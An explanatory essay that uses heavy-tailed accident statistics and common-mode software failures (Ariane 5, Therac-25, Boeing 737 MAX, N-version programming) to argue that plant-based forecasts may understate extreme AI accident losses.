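# Software accidents and fleet-wide failures as a guide to how severe AI accidents could be

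## Severity, heavy tails and reference classes

An AI accident is harm that an AI system causes without anyone intending it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes accidents from misuse, where people cause harm on purpose, and from misalignment, where a system works against what its developers intended. Insurers, regulators and forecasters want to know how severe an AI accident could be. AI's history is too short for them to start from its worst recorded accidents, as they would with an older technology. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes most existing work on catastrophic AI risk as qualitative, with little precedent to draw on. Anyone who wants a numerical estimate therefore has to use another technology's accident record, and the estimate depends heavily on which record they choose.

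### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to estimate the chance or size of a new one. Every event belongs to many such sets. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek points out that an event's probability can change with how it is classified, and argues that most theories of probability face some version of this problem. A first major AI accident would be a single case, and *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) describes the traditional problem as an obstacle to estimating the probability of a single case.

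Workplace deaths in China show how much the choice of reference class can change an estimate of severity. In *Size–Frequency Distribution Characteristic of Fatalities Due to Workplace Accidents and Industry Dependency*, Zhou, Liu and Wang (2025) counted fatal accidents by industry over roughly a decade. In coal mining, 55 of 1,554 fatal accidents killed ten or more people, or 1 in 28. In construction, 5 of 4,756 did, or about 1 in 950. Suppose a fatal accident happens while a crew is building a new mine shaft, and the first report gives no death toll. It could defensibly be classed as either mining or construction, but the estimated chance of ten or more deaths is over thirty times higher if it is classed as mining.

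The gap arises because gas explosions kill many miners together, while falls and falling objects usually kill one builder. A forecaster who picks a reference class is claiming that the new accident will do its damage the way the old ones did. The forecast also inherits any bias in how those accidents were recorded. In the same data, 115 of 2,895 fatal transport accidents killed ten or more people, a larger share than in coal mining, but reporting sites miss many small traffic accidents, which inflates the share of large ones.

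### How often and how bad

Frequency is how many accidents happen in a given period or amount of use, and severity is how much harm one accident does. Good brakes reduce the number of car crashes, while seat belts reduce the harm in each. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which applies accident theory to advanced AI, notes that the literature often draws this distinction because some precautions affect only frequency or only severity.

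Nuclear power is the best-documented example. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, studied 99 nuclear events and found that the rate of incidents fell by roughly 70% after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, but the relative likelihood of large and small losses did not detectably change. With a bigger database of 174 events, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, found that around 1980 the median loss became about 3.5 times smaller while extreme losses became relatively more likely. The two studies disagree about the shape of the distribution of losses, but neither supports the idea that an industry with fewer accidents will also have less severe worst accidents.

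AI may be developing in a similar direction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, finds that incidents per unit of use appear to be falling and the largest loss from a single incident rising. It cites an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 as an early case, and warns that losses could become heavy-tailed if nobody works to control the extremes.

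### What a heavy tail is

Trujillo (2016), in *Industrial Accidents*, contrasts the death tolls of major industrial accidents between 1917 and 2011 with the heights of adult men in Spain. The men averaged 1.72 metres in 2001, and none was half or twice that height. Among the 85 accidents that killed at least 20 people, the median toll was 40, but a few enormous accidents pulled the mean up to 147. If heights were distributed like this, about one Spaniard in a hundred would be 17 metres tall. The gas leak at Bhopal in India in 1984 killed 3,787 people by the count Trujillo uses, and some estimates run to 20,000.

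A distribution has a heavy tail when extreme values are so likely that a few events can make up most of the total. The usual way to write one is a power law:

P(severity > x) ≈ C·x^(−α)

The left side is the probability that an accident is worse than x. The constant C sets the overall level, and the tail exponent α controls how fast the probability falls as x grows. A smaller α means a heavier tail. The formula normally holds only above some minimum severity, so it can be quite wrong about small accidents.

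Multiplying x by ten multiplies the probability by 10^(−α), so each tenfold rise in severity cuts the probability by a factor of 100 if α is 2 and by a factor of 10 if α is 1. Suppose that one accident in a hundred costs more than $1 million. Then one in 100 million costs more than $1 billion if α is 2, compared with one in 100,000 if α is 1. Two forecasters who agree about million-dollar accidents can therefore differ by a factor of 1,000 on the probability of billion-dollar ones.

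The theoretical mean cost of an accident is infinite whenever α is 1 or less. If accidents are sorted into bands of $1 million to $10 million, $10 million to $100 million, and so on, then at α = 1 the accidents in each band are ten times rarer than those in the band below and ten times as costly, so every band adds the same amount to the mean. The formula puts no upper limit on cost, so the bands never end and the sum grows without limit. Below α = 1, each band adds more than the one before. At α = 2, each band adds only a tenth as much as the one before, and the sum settles to a finite value.

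Chen and Wang (2024) argue in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that models with an infinite mean often fit the data better than the alternatives, even though the world's money and population are finite and no real accident can cost an infinite amount. One can always impose a maximum loss, but the results then depend on how it is imposed and can mislead. In practice, an infinite mean makes sample averages unreliable. Mark Newman explains in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that the average of any one sample may look modest, but over repeated samples it must occasionally be huge. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 accounts for nearly 60% of all the damage in the database that Wheatley and colleagues compiled for 1946 to 2014, so an average taken in 2010 would have left out more than half of the damage recorded by 2014.

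Measured exponents vary widely between industries:

| Record | Unit of severity | Tail exponent α | A tenfold rise in severity divides the probability by about | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction accidents, China | deaths | 2.92 | 830 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Coal-mining accidents, China | deaths | 1.55 | 35 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Major industrial accidents, 1917–2011 | deaths | 0.93 | 8.5 | Trujillo |
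| Banks' operational losses, by business line | money | 0.7–1.2 | 5–16 | Chen and Wang |
| Cyber losses | money | 0.6–0.7 | 4–5 | Chen and Wang |
| Nuclear accidents after 1980 | money, with a price per death | 0.55 | 3.5 | Wheatley and colleagues |

(Trujillo's published figure is 1.931, which describes the density of the distribution. The tail exponent is one lower.)

These numbers are less exact than they look, because the tail contains few events. In *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023), Klar re-examined the costs of 125 nuclear incidents above $10 million and got exponents of 0.49, 0.76 and 0.57 at three different cut-off points, but an infinite mean remained very likely. Extrapolating beyond the data is even less reliable. Trujillo's curve implies that one major accident in a thousand would kill 30,000 people or more, far more than any accident in the data, and Trujillo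 asks whether some physical limit would keep the toll below that.

### Why industrial plants, and what the comparison assumes

Writers on AI risk often compare AI with hazardous industries. Kolt (2023), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, compares proposals for regulating AI with the safeguards used in nuclear energy, aviation and biosafety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* compares AI developers' safety norms with those of high-stakes industries and finds that developers have the attitude of consumer-software companies instead. Industrial plants are a useful comparison for forecasters partly because their accidents can kill many people and are hard to hide completely, and because researchers have decades of cases to count.

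Wheatley and colleagues make such a forecast by modeling the number of accidents per year and the damage from each one. They estimate 0.002 to 0.003 accidents per reactor per year with damage above $20 million, or about one a year worldwide. They draw the damage separately for each accident from the same heavy-tailed distribution. Combining the two parts gives estimates such as a 50% chance of another loss at least as large as Fukushima within 50 years.

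The number of accidents per year follows a Poisson model, in which one accident makes another neither more nor less likely. The justification is half a sentence long, "separate nuclear events should occur independently". If the average is one accident a year, the model puts the chance of ten or more in the same year at about one in nine million. A very bad year is therefore almost always the result of one very severe accident, and the forecast assigns almost no probability to a hundred reactors failing on the same morning.

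For reactors this is a fair approximation. They differ so much in design, age, site and crew that some nuclear experts think each one is too individual for statistics to apply at all. But the approximation sometimes fails. The 2011 tsunami led to core damage in three reactors at Fukushima, and Sornette and colleagues leave open whether to count that as one event or three. They also criticise the industry's own method, probabilistic safety assessment, in which engineers map out chains of failures and assign a probability to each. Their objection is that it covers only single units and neglects triggers that affect a large area.

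### What is different about software

Software violates the assumption more thoroughly. The US Food and Drug Administration's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), written for makers of medical devices, lists how software differs from hardware. A manufacturer can easily produce thousands of copies of a program that "function exactly the same as the original", so every copy contains any design mistake in the original. Programs do not wear out, so no gradual decline spreads failures over the years or gives warning of them. They are also quick to change, and a supplier that sends one update to every customer changes every copy at nearly the same time.

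That last property lets a supplier correct a mistake everywhere, but changes to software can also introduce defects. The FDA analysed 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 to software problems. In 192 of those 242, a change made after the product was first distributed had introduced the defect.

On 29 February 2024, self-service payment failed for about 14 hours at unstaffed petrol stations across New Zealand. According to RNZ's *Finding issue behind petrol station leap day glitch took some 'head scratching'* (2024), the supplier, Invenco, had run its system for 15 years without leap-day trouble until a recent upgrade introduced a date-handling mistake. Invenco supplies about 1,200 sites, 80 to 90% of the country's stations.

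The mistake in the code was a fault, meaning a defect in a design, program or configuration, whether or not it has yet caused harm. Until 29 February the fault was latent, meaning it was present in running systems but had no effect. The date was the trigger, the circumstance that turns a fault into a failure. The failure occurred when the pumps stopped taking payment. These terms are close to the standard ones in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which calls a latent fault "dormant" and adds an intermediate stage, the error, for a wrong internal state that has not yet reached the user.

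A single bad line of code was enough to stop the card readers nationwide, on a date known in advance. If they had been wearing out instead, they would have failed one at a time over several years, and a repair crew could have kept up. A plant-style model fitted to those scattered breakdowns would have rated a nationwide stoppage as next to impossible.

The thesis to test is that software failures are more likely to cause extreme losses than a record of independent plant accidents would suggest, because every copy of a program carries the same fault and many systems can fail from one cause. If AI systems fail the way other software does, forecasts of AI accidents based on accidents at industrial plants underestimate the risk of extreme losses.

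A fair test has to keep deaths and financial losses separate throughout. Wheatley and colleagues combine them by adding $6 million to the cost of an accident for each death. That is reasonable for nuclear power but misleading here, because the 3,787 deaths at Bhopal would count as about $23 billion, the same as a computer outage that cost $23 billion and killed nobody.

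## What a common-mode failure is, and why identical backups do not prevent it

A common-mode failure is the failure of several systems, or of a system and its backup, from one shared cause. New Zealand's petrol pumps failed this way on leap day. Engineers more often say "common-cause failure", and some use "common-mode" only for a subcategory. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of university lecture slides, Rausand and Lundteigen collect five definitions and report that none has won general acceptance after almost five decades of work on the subject. All five require a shared cause and limit the period in which the failures must occur, for instance to a single flight. That limit makes sense for a backup, which has to work only while the main unit is down, but it is too narrow for a fleet, where one fault can cause accidents months apart.

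Other kinds of failure can look like a common-mode failure from outside. In a cascade, the failure of one unit makes the next one fail. Zio (2025) gives the 2003 blackout in the north-east of North America as an example. When components share a load and one drops out, the rest carry more and become more likely to fail. Zio's example of a common cause, by contrast, is the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant. In contagion, one system passes something harmful to another, as when a computer worm copies itself from machine to machine. Failures can also coincide by chance. If each of 10,000 machines independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down on a given day, about ten will break down on an ordinary day without any shared cause.

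In a common-mode failure, the other units would have failed even if the first had kept working, whereas in a cascade or contagion they would probably have survived. Circuit breakers and firewalls interrupt what passes between systems, so they are little help against a fault that every system already contains. Real events can mix the types. A worm, for example, spreads from one system to another, usually by exploiting a weakness that all its victims share.

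### Fault, trigger and moment

Copies of a program always share its faults. They may or may not all meet the trigger, and if they do, they may or may not meet it at the same moment. Asking about the fault, the trigger and the moment separately sorts most of the well-known software accidents:

| Systems | Same fault? | Same trigger? | Same moment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance units of the rockets Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 | yes | no, only Ariane 5 gained speed fast enough | no |
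| Therac-25 radiotherapy machines, 1985–87 | yes | yes, certain operator inputs | no, weeks or months apart |
| Boeing 737 MAX airliners, 2018 and 2019 | yes | yes, a false sensor reading | no, about four months apart |
| Windows computers in the CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | yes | yes, loading a faulty update | nearly, within hours |
| New Zealand payment terminals, 2024 | yes | yes, the date | yes |
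| Ariane 5's main and backup guidance units, 1996 | yes | yes, the rocket's own speed | yes, a fraction of a second apart |

When systems share only a fault, one can fail while the rest run for years. If they also share a trigger, the main effect is more frequent accidents, each no worse than one machine can cause. After the first one or two, somebody can in principle ground the fleet or correct the fault. If the systems also fail at the same moment, nobody gets that chance, and the failures together make a single, more severe accident.

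### Ariane 5 Flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to calculate a rocket's orientation and movement. The main computer used these readings to steer the rocket by swivelling its engine nozzles. The rocket carried two reference units with identical hardware and software. One was active while the other ran on standby, and the main computer would switch to the second if the first failed.

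The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. It included an alignment function, which finds the direction of gravity and of north before launch. On Ariane 4 this function kept running until about 40 seconds after lift-off. If the countdown stopped in its last seconds, this let ground crews restart it without repeating the alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. They had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need this feature, but the project kept it for commonality, presumably because nobody wanted to alter software that worked.

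One of the numbers that the function calculates, the horizontal bias, depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, which built up five times faster on Ariane 5 than on Ariane 4. According to *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996), the program had to convert this number from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. At 36.7 seconds after main-engine ignition, the number became too large, the conversion failed, and the backup unit shut down. The active unit shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later (Le Lann gives 0.072 seconds), and the main computer could not switch to the backup because it had already failed.

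The active unit's last output was diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The sudden turn tore the rocket apart at 39 seconds, and the self-destruct system fired as designed. Nobody was aboard. Le Lann puts the loss at about 1.9 billion francs, or $370 million, plus a year's delay.

The engineers had looked for this kind of failure. They analysed every operation that could raise an exception, the signal that an instruction has failed, and found seven variables at risk. But the project had set a maximum workload of 80% for the unit's computer, and protecting a variable uses some of that capacity. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, reasoning that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety, which was wrong for horizontal bias. The Inquiry Board found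 no evidence that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements.

The failed conversion need not have destroyed the rocket. The specification required a unit to respond to any exception by reporting the problem, storing a record of it and stopping its processor. A unit that stops in flight cannot restart, because its orientation is too difficult to recalculate. The Board attributed this rule to a culture of "only addressing random hardware failures". Shutting down quickly and handing over to the other unit makes sense when a chip breaks at random, because the other unit's chip is almost certainly fine, but on Flight 501 the rule shut down both units even though their hardware was working.

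Realistic tests could have exposed the fault. The project had planned to include the real reference units in its simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 it decided to use software stand-ins. After the accident, simulations that combined the unit's software with the actual trajectory reproduced the failure. In *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency said it would stop the alignment function after lift-off, end the practice of shutting down the processor when it detects a fault, and review how the rocket handles double failures.

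Le Lann disputes the Board's diagnosis of software errors and blames system engineering, meaning how the requirements were captured and how the computing system as a whole was designed. Under either diagnosis, both units on board inherited the same mistake, and any additional identical unit would have shut down in the same fraction of a second. But if Le Lann is right, having a second team write the backup's software may not solve the problem, because a team working from the same incomplete requirements could easily make the same mistake.

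### How much a small shared part matters

Backups look so effective on paper because the probabilities of independent failures multiply. If a unit has a 0.001 chance of failing on a mission, two independent units both fail with probability 0.001 × 0.001 = 10^(−6), or one in a million. The beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, corrects this calculation with a single number. β is the fraction of a unit's failures that come from a shared cause, and the model assumes that a shared cause disables every unit. If each unit fails with probability p, then approximately

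P(both fail) ≈ [(1 − β)p]² + βp

The squared term covers separate failures that happen to coincide, and βp covers shared ones. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, separate failures contribute 0.8 in a million and shared failures contribute 100 in a million. A backup that shares a tenth of its failures with the main unit is therefore about a hundred times less effective than the independent calculation suggests. Adding a third unit barely helps, because it leaves βp unchanged:

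| Share of failures in common (β) | Probability that both of two units fail | Probability that all three of three units fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 0.5% | 1 in 170,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Engineers usually choose β by judgment or from a checklist. Rausand and Lundteigen report that the checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives 0.5% to 5% for the logic part of a safety system and 1% to 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. They say its scores seem a bit arbitrary. A checklist from 1987 gives 30% if every answer is the worst possible.

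All of these values are far too low for a design fault in identical software. When two copies receive the same inputs, as on Ariane 5, nearly all failures from such a fault are shared, so β is close to 100% and the backup adds almost no protection. In a fleet whose members receive different inputs, fewer failures coincide in any given hour, even though every copy has the fault. The nuclear power forecasts that treat accidents as independent in effect use a β of zero between sites.

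### Whether separately written programs help

If copies fail together, an obvious remedy is to run different programs. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from one specification, and the system runs them all and uses the majority answer. Two-program versions were in service by the mid-1980s. A lasting disagreement between two programs disconnected the slat and flap control on the Airbus A310, and turned the signals red on Swedish railways around Gothenburg. Such systems miss a mistake if both programs make it at the same time.

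Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran the 27 accepted programs on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

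Individually, the 27 programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also shared faults, which makes a shared teacher or classroom an unlikely explanation. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student forgot the case in which the angle between them is 180 degrees.

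The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also produced several faults that other programs shared, which weakens the objection that the programmers were students. Advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misdescribing it. The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and in the original paper Knight and Leveson say they do not know whether the result extends to other programs.

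Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why independent work need not produce independent failures. Some inputs are harder than others for everybody. For an input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programmers who might do the job whose programs would fail on x. Now choose two programmers independently. On that input both their programs fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs the system will meet gives

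P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. Assuming independence would give only the term (E[θ])². Since variance is never negative, joint failures are on average at least that common, and more common unless every input is equally hard.

Suppose that 99% of inputs are easy and no program fails on them, while on the other 1% a tenth of programs fail. A single program then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Two programs both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 10^(−4), a hundred times the 10^(−6) we would expect if failures were independent. The beta-factor model gave about the same answer with β at 10%, because if one program has failed, the input must be a hard one, so the other has a 10% chance of failing too.

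In the same example, two identical copies fail together with probability 0.001. Writing the second program separately makes joint failure ten times rarer, but it would be a thousand times rarer if the two programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson accept that N-version programming may still work, but warn that it may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts. They suggest not using it where a failure could endanger lives until there is more evidence. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, majority voting among five programs cuts the failure probability about a hundredfold, whereas the independence calculation predicts a cut of more than a hundred-thousandfold. They invented the distribution of difficulty for this illustration because nobody had measured one. They also point out that on any input where more than half of programmers go wrong, adding more programs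 makes a wrong majority more likely.

AI coding tools have made it easy to repeat these experiments. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the interceptor specification to a range of AI coding agents and accepted 48 programs. On a million tests they counted 429 joint failures, against about 115 expected under independence. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. That overstates the typical benefit, because one very bad program accounts for over half of all the individual failures. The other 47 programs failed about 173 times on average. Many of the remaining failures came from a single geometrical mistake, which appeared in programs from different agents and in different programming languages. Majority voting cannot correct a mistake when most of the programs being compared make it.

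*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested voting among AI-written programs on a wider set of 224 programming problems. Voting achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when all the programs came from the same AI model.

Forcing teams to use different methods can in principle make joint failures rarer than they would be if the failures were independent, according to a result by Littlewood and Miller. This happens when the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. Ghanem (2026) cites the result in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, which applies the same mathematics to AI models that write and check code. But Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*,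 argue that no experiment can establish independence at the reliability safety-critical systems need. A joint failure that happens once in a billion hours would take more than 100,000 years, on average, to appear in one test system.

Nogueira and colleagues say that cost and disappointing gains have limited N-version programming to niche, high-assurance domains. Most other fleets run copies of a single program, so a design fault in it can affect every member.

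## One fault that causes accidents one at a time: Therac-25 and the Boeing 737 MAX

When the copies of a program share a fault but meet its trigger at different moments, as with the Therac-25 and the Boeing 737 MAX, the number of accidents depends on how long the fault stays in use:

expected accidents before removal = N × r × T

The fault causes N × r × T accidents on average, where N is the number of units in the fleet, r is the accident rate per unit per year, and T is the number of years until somebody recognises and removes the fault. If 1,000 machines each have one accident every 500 years on average, the fleet has two a year, and a fault that lasts three years causes six.

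T usually depends on the accidents themselves, because they are what lead people to the fault. Suppose that nobody recognises it until the k-th accident, and that removing it then takes another τ years. The average wait for k accidents is k/(N × r) years, so the formula becomes

expected accidents before removal = k + N × r × τ

A larger fleet has its first accident sooner, which helps people find the fault, but it also has more accidents each month while they fix the fault.

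### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs its history from lawsuits and the files of American and Canadian regulators. Hospitals installed eleven of the machines. Some had been running since 1983, apparently without incident, when the first of six known overdoses occurred in June 1985. Absorbed radiation was then measured in rads, and a typical treatment delivered about 200.

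| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | What happened to the patient | AECL's explanation at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | lost a breast and the use of an arm | not possible |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | severe hip damage; died of cancer | faulty position switch |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | unknown, probably lower | needed skin grafts; minor disability | not possible |
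| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | paralysed; died after five months | perhaps an electrical problem |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 4,000–25,000 | died after three weeks | software error |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | died in April, already terminally ill | a different software error |

The Therac-25 treated patients with either an electron beam or X-rays. In electron mode, magnets spread the beam to a safe intensity. In X-ray mode, the beam struck a target that converted it to X-rays, which then passed through a filter. The filter absorbed so much radiation that the beam current had to be about 100 times greater than in electron mode. A turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam's path. If the X-ray current came on when the turntable was not in the X-ray position, the patient received an enormous dose. Earlier machines had mechanical and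 electrical interlocks to prevent this, but the Therac-25's manufacturer, AECL, left much of the job to software.

At Tyler, the operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed that the prescription was for electrons, moved the cursor up to correct the entry, and returned to the bottom of the screen, all within eight seconds. The program ran several tasks at once, which communicated through shared variables. One task treated data entry as complete once the cursor had reached the bottom of the screen, even if the operator then moved it away. It loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds. It should have checked for edits throughout that time, but a misplaced instruction made it stop checking after the first of several short delays. Meanwhile, another task read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.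 The program never compared the beam settings with the turntable position, so the beam came on at X-ray strength with only the electron equipment in its path.

Programmers call this a race condition, a fault whose effect depends on which of several concurrent tasks acts first. Only a fast typist could trigger it, which helps to explain why the Tyler hospital had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first accident. The accident rate r was probably rising as operators became faster with practice. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the failure until Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, worked out with the operator that it occurred only when the editing was quick.

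The Yakima overdose of January 1987 came from a different error, which Leveson and Turner also describe. While the operator set up a treatment, the program ran a test routine several hundred times and added one to a counter on each pass. If the counter was not zero, the program checked the turntable's position. The counter was stored in a single byte, which cannot hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The Ariane 5 failure also involved a number too large for the space reserved for it. At Yakima, the operator pressed the "set" button just as the counter returned to zero. The turntable was still in the position for aligning the patient, with a mirror where the X-ray target should have been, and the beam came on at full energy. AECL corrected the error by storing a fixed value instead of counting.

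Nobody can establish which errors caused the first three overdoses, although an FDA official thought the counter probably caused the one at Hamilton. By February 1987 the FDA knew of two more software problems that could expose patients to radiation, and one of its directors was not convinced that these were the only ones left. Removing the Tyler fault alone would therefore have lowered r, but not to zero. The FDA insisted that the turntable have a hardware interlock that would work whatever the software did.

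### What AECL told the hospitals

Nobody identified the software as the cause until after the fifth accident, partly because the hospitals did not know about one another's accidents. After the Marietta overdose, the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the beam could come on without the magnets spreading it, and AECL's engineers replied three days later that it could not. After the Hamilton overdose, AECL blamed a switch that reported the turntable's position, although it could not reproduce the failure. It wrote to American users asking them to check the turntable by eye, but did not mention that a patient had been injured. It then redesigned the switch arrangement and claimed that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer.

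That claim influenced the staff at Yakima when a patient developed striped burns three months later. They X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. Their physicist later wrote that after such an improvement they had not believed the machine could be at fault. In February 1986 AECL sent them two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not have caused the damage, and said there had "apparently been no other instances" of similar damage. By then AECL had investigated the Hamilton accident, the previous summer, and the Marietta patient had sued.

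A month later, Hager asked AECL whether it knew of any other overexposures. By his account, its staff, including the quality assurance manager, said it knew of none. The hospital called in an independent engineering firm, which found no electrical problem. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April 1986, and the second Tyler patient received a fatal overdose four days later.

AECL then identified the error within days, but took much longer to remove it. Its first remedy was a letter asking hospitals to pull the cap off the cursor-up key and tape over the contacts underneath. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard. AECL and the FDA were still exchanging versions of a repair plan nine months later, when the second Yakima accident happened. An AECL manager said the planned changes would have prevented the accident. In February 1987, 20 months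 after the first known overdose, the American and Canadian regulators told AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment with the machine.

### The same error on the Therac-20

AECL had reused some software from the older Therac-20 in the Therac-25. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiotherapy centre in Chicago, wondered whether his Therac-20 had the same problem. Whenever a new class of students began using the machine, it blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers, sometimes three times a week, and then it worked normally for months. The students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger found that certain editing sequences triggered the same error as at Tyler. Leveson and Turner call the error "just a nuisance" on the Therac-20, because independent circuits monitored the beam and stopped it from turning on.

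The accident rate r is therefore how often the software fails multiplied by the probability that a failure hurts somebody. On the Chicago machine, the software failed often, but a failure had almost no chance of hurting anyone. The two models differed in other ways too, but these circuits directly kept the error from reaching the patient, so the comparison is strong evidence that a hardware barrier can keep a software fault from killing people. The circuits also made the fault easy to ignore, and nobody traced the blown fuses to the software until people had died on another machine.

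AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 could not have predicted any of this, because it explicitly left out any remaining software errors. The analysis used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could lead to a hazard. The company assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and that only faulty hardware or random disturbances would make the computer go wrong. On that basis, it put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10^(−11), and the probability that it would select the wrong mode at 4 × 10^(−9), without justifying either number.

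Such numbers are common, according to *The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017). In 30 years of investigating software accidents and reading reports on them, Leveson found that before every one, a risk assessment had convinced decision-makers that the accident could not occur. These cases show that a tiny calculated probability is little reassurance if the calculation leaves out design faults. Because the sample includes only systems that had accidents, it cannot be used to estimate how often such assessments are wrong.

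### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX followed a similar pattern, but each accident was far deadlier because each aircraft carried more than a hundred people. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, draws on the Indonesian and Ethiopian accident reports and Boeing's internal documents. The MAX entered service in May 2017 with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the aircraft's nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, seemed too high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one. A false reading could make MCAS push the nose down in normal flight, and push it down again after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

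On 28 October 2018 this happened on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, after a mechanic had fitted a faulty sensor that day. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the control that MCAS was moving. They landed safely, but the captain did not record this remedy in the maintenance log. The next day another crew in the same aircraft fought more than 20 nose-down commands before crashing into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, 132 days later, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and all 157 people aboard died. Every MAX had the fault, but a bad sensor reading triggered it only on the aircraft with that sensor, so there was no reason for two to crash on the same day.

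In December 2018, between the crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) predicted that if Boeing never changed MCAS, an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 further fatal crashes in 30 years, killing over 2,900 people. This prediction already took into account the emergency instructions that the FAA had sent to pilots. With these numbers, the formula gives 4,800 × r × 30 = 15, so r is about one fatal crash per 9,600 aircraft-years.

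The FAA let the MAX keep flying because it expected a fix by July 2019, and at that crash rate the wait looked fairly safe. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, which brought the fleet to 387. If deliveries were steady, the fleet accumulated about 113 aircraft-years in those 132 days, and the chance of a crash at that rate was about 1 in 85.

But the estimate assumed that only 1 pilot in 100 would react wrongly when MCAS activated by mistake. In the three activations that the House committee describes, two crews lost control and the third had an extra pilot to help. Replacing 1 in 100 with 2 in 3 in the FAA's calculation raises the expected number of crashes in the 132 days from 0.012 to about 0.8. Three cases are too few for a reliable rate, and other crews may have recovered without reporting the problem. Still, Boeing had its own evidence that the assumption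 was optimistic. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator, compared with the four seconds that FAA guidance allows, and described the result as catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA.

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days of the second crash, but repairing it took much longer. In November 2018 a Boeing official had told American Airlines pilots that the software changes might take six weeks, and 22 months later the aircraft was still grounded. T ends when people stop using the faulty units, so a regulator can cut it short without waiting for a repair.

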